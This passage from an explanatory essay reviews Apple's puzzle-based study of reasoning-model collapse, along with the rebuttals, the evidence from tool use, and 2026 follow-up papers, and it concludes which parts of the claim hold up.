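Chan also observed that models do much better with three pairs when the prompt uses one of the puzzle's common names, such as "missionaries and cannibals", instead of referring to actors and agents. Some of their success probably comes from memorised solutions, and Chan considers this the best argument in Apple's favour.

Lawsen's reply gives no examples to support its claim that models lost marks for correctly recognising unsolvable puzzles. Khan and colleagues found that OpenAI's o4-mini, without tools, sometimes declared solvable river crossings "logically impossible". A model that makes this mistake should get credit for calling a puzzle unsolvable only if it can also prove its answer.

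### Programs, tools and the ability being measured

A 15-disk Tower of Hanoi solution has 32,767 moves and would take about 330,000 tokens to write out. In Lawsen's test, the models used fewer than 5,000 tokens to write a program for it. This shows that they know the algorithm, but it doesn't show that they could have discovered it, because the program is a standard textbook exercise. The test also leaves open whether they can carry out the algorithm by hand.

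Apple's experiment with a supplied algorithm is consistent with the same explanation, since giving the models the method would not help if they already knew it. Shojaee and colleagues repeated the experiment on Checker Jumping to check whether the result was peculiar to a famous puzzle. But the procedure they supplied there is a search that tries moves and backs out of dead ends. It doesn't specify the next move, so following it could take far more steps than the solution. The second experiment therefore gives little support to the claim that models can't follow prescribed steps.

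Models score higher when they can run programs. Khan and colleagues let o4-mini and GPT-4o use Python on a river crossing with 20 pairs and a boat for four. GPT-4o ran a flawed plan and returned an invalid solution. o4-mini simulated its first plan, found the mistake and switched to one that worked. This was only one puzzle, so the result is more an illustration than a measurement. In *Thinking Isn't an Illusion*, Song, Yue and Zhang (2025) gave models a Python interpreter and a scratchpad for Apple's puzzles and found that reasoning models with tools beat non-reasoning ones.

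Shojaee and colleagues answer that tools defeat the purpose of the test, as a calculator would in an exam on integration by hand. Chan replies that a person asked for 1,023 moves would also write a program, and that choosing the right method is part of reasoning. They disagree about which ability the test should measure. A program is the wrong answer if the test is meant to measure exact execution without help, but if it is meant to measure problem solving, forbidding programs adds a restriction that users don't face.

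### Results from 2026

*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) tests newer models, such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Pro, on nine kinds of puzzle, including Tower of Hanoi. It again describes a sharp collapse once the solution becomes longer than a model can keep track of. The paper lists the models' context windows, which are 400,000 tokens for GPT-5 Pro and over a million for Gemini. A context window covers both the prompt and the response, so an auditor would still need the output cap.

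*LEAD* traces most failures in long tasks to execution rather than planning, and finds that models need to divide a long task into parts to stay reliable. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports that leading models lose accuracy on exact step-by-step tasks beyond roughly 19 to 31 steps. The older models Apple tested managed over 100 moves in Tower of Hanoi, so the threshold depends on the task.

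The gap between results with and without tools has also persisted. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) tested two leading models on a different task, in which the number of dependent steps can be increased. At a depth of 255 without tools, one model answered 1 of 100 questions correctly and the other none, about what guessing would achieve. All of those requests completed, so failed connections can't explain the result. With tools, the score was 44 out of 50, counting unfinished runs as failures.

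### Which parts of the claim survive

Apple's central observation still holds. When the models it tested wrote out the moves themselves, their accuracy fell from nearly perfect to almost zero as the puzzles grew. In Tower of Hanoi, this happened at sizes that needed less than a tenth of the token limit. Other researchers have found similar drops in newer models. The observation that the models' reasoning got shorter also holds, as does the finding that supplying an algorithm did not prevent the failure in Tower of Hanoi.

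The interpretation is weaker. Accumulating errors can explain most of the fall at 7 and 8 disks. From 9 disks, at least one model stopped trying, which would shorten its reasoning even if it could reason further. The output cap becomes the limit at about 12 or 13 disks. These boundaries are approximate because they combine evidence from different models. The unsolvable river crossings provide no evidence. The failures at three pairs apply only to the models Apple tested, since Gemini 2.5 Pro could solve such puzzles.

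These results do not establish a fundamental barrier to generalisable reasoning. Such a barrier would have to persist when models keep working, check their steps and use suitable methods. The million-step result and the tool studies are evidence against one on tasks of this kind. There is good support for the narrower claim that a reasoning model is unreliable at carrying out hundreds of exact steps in one unaided response.
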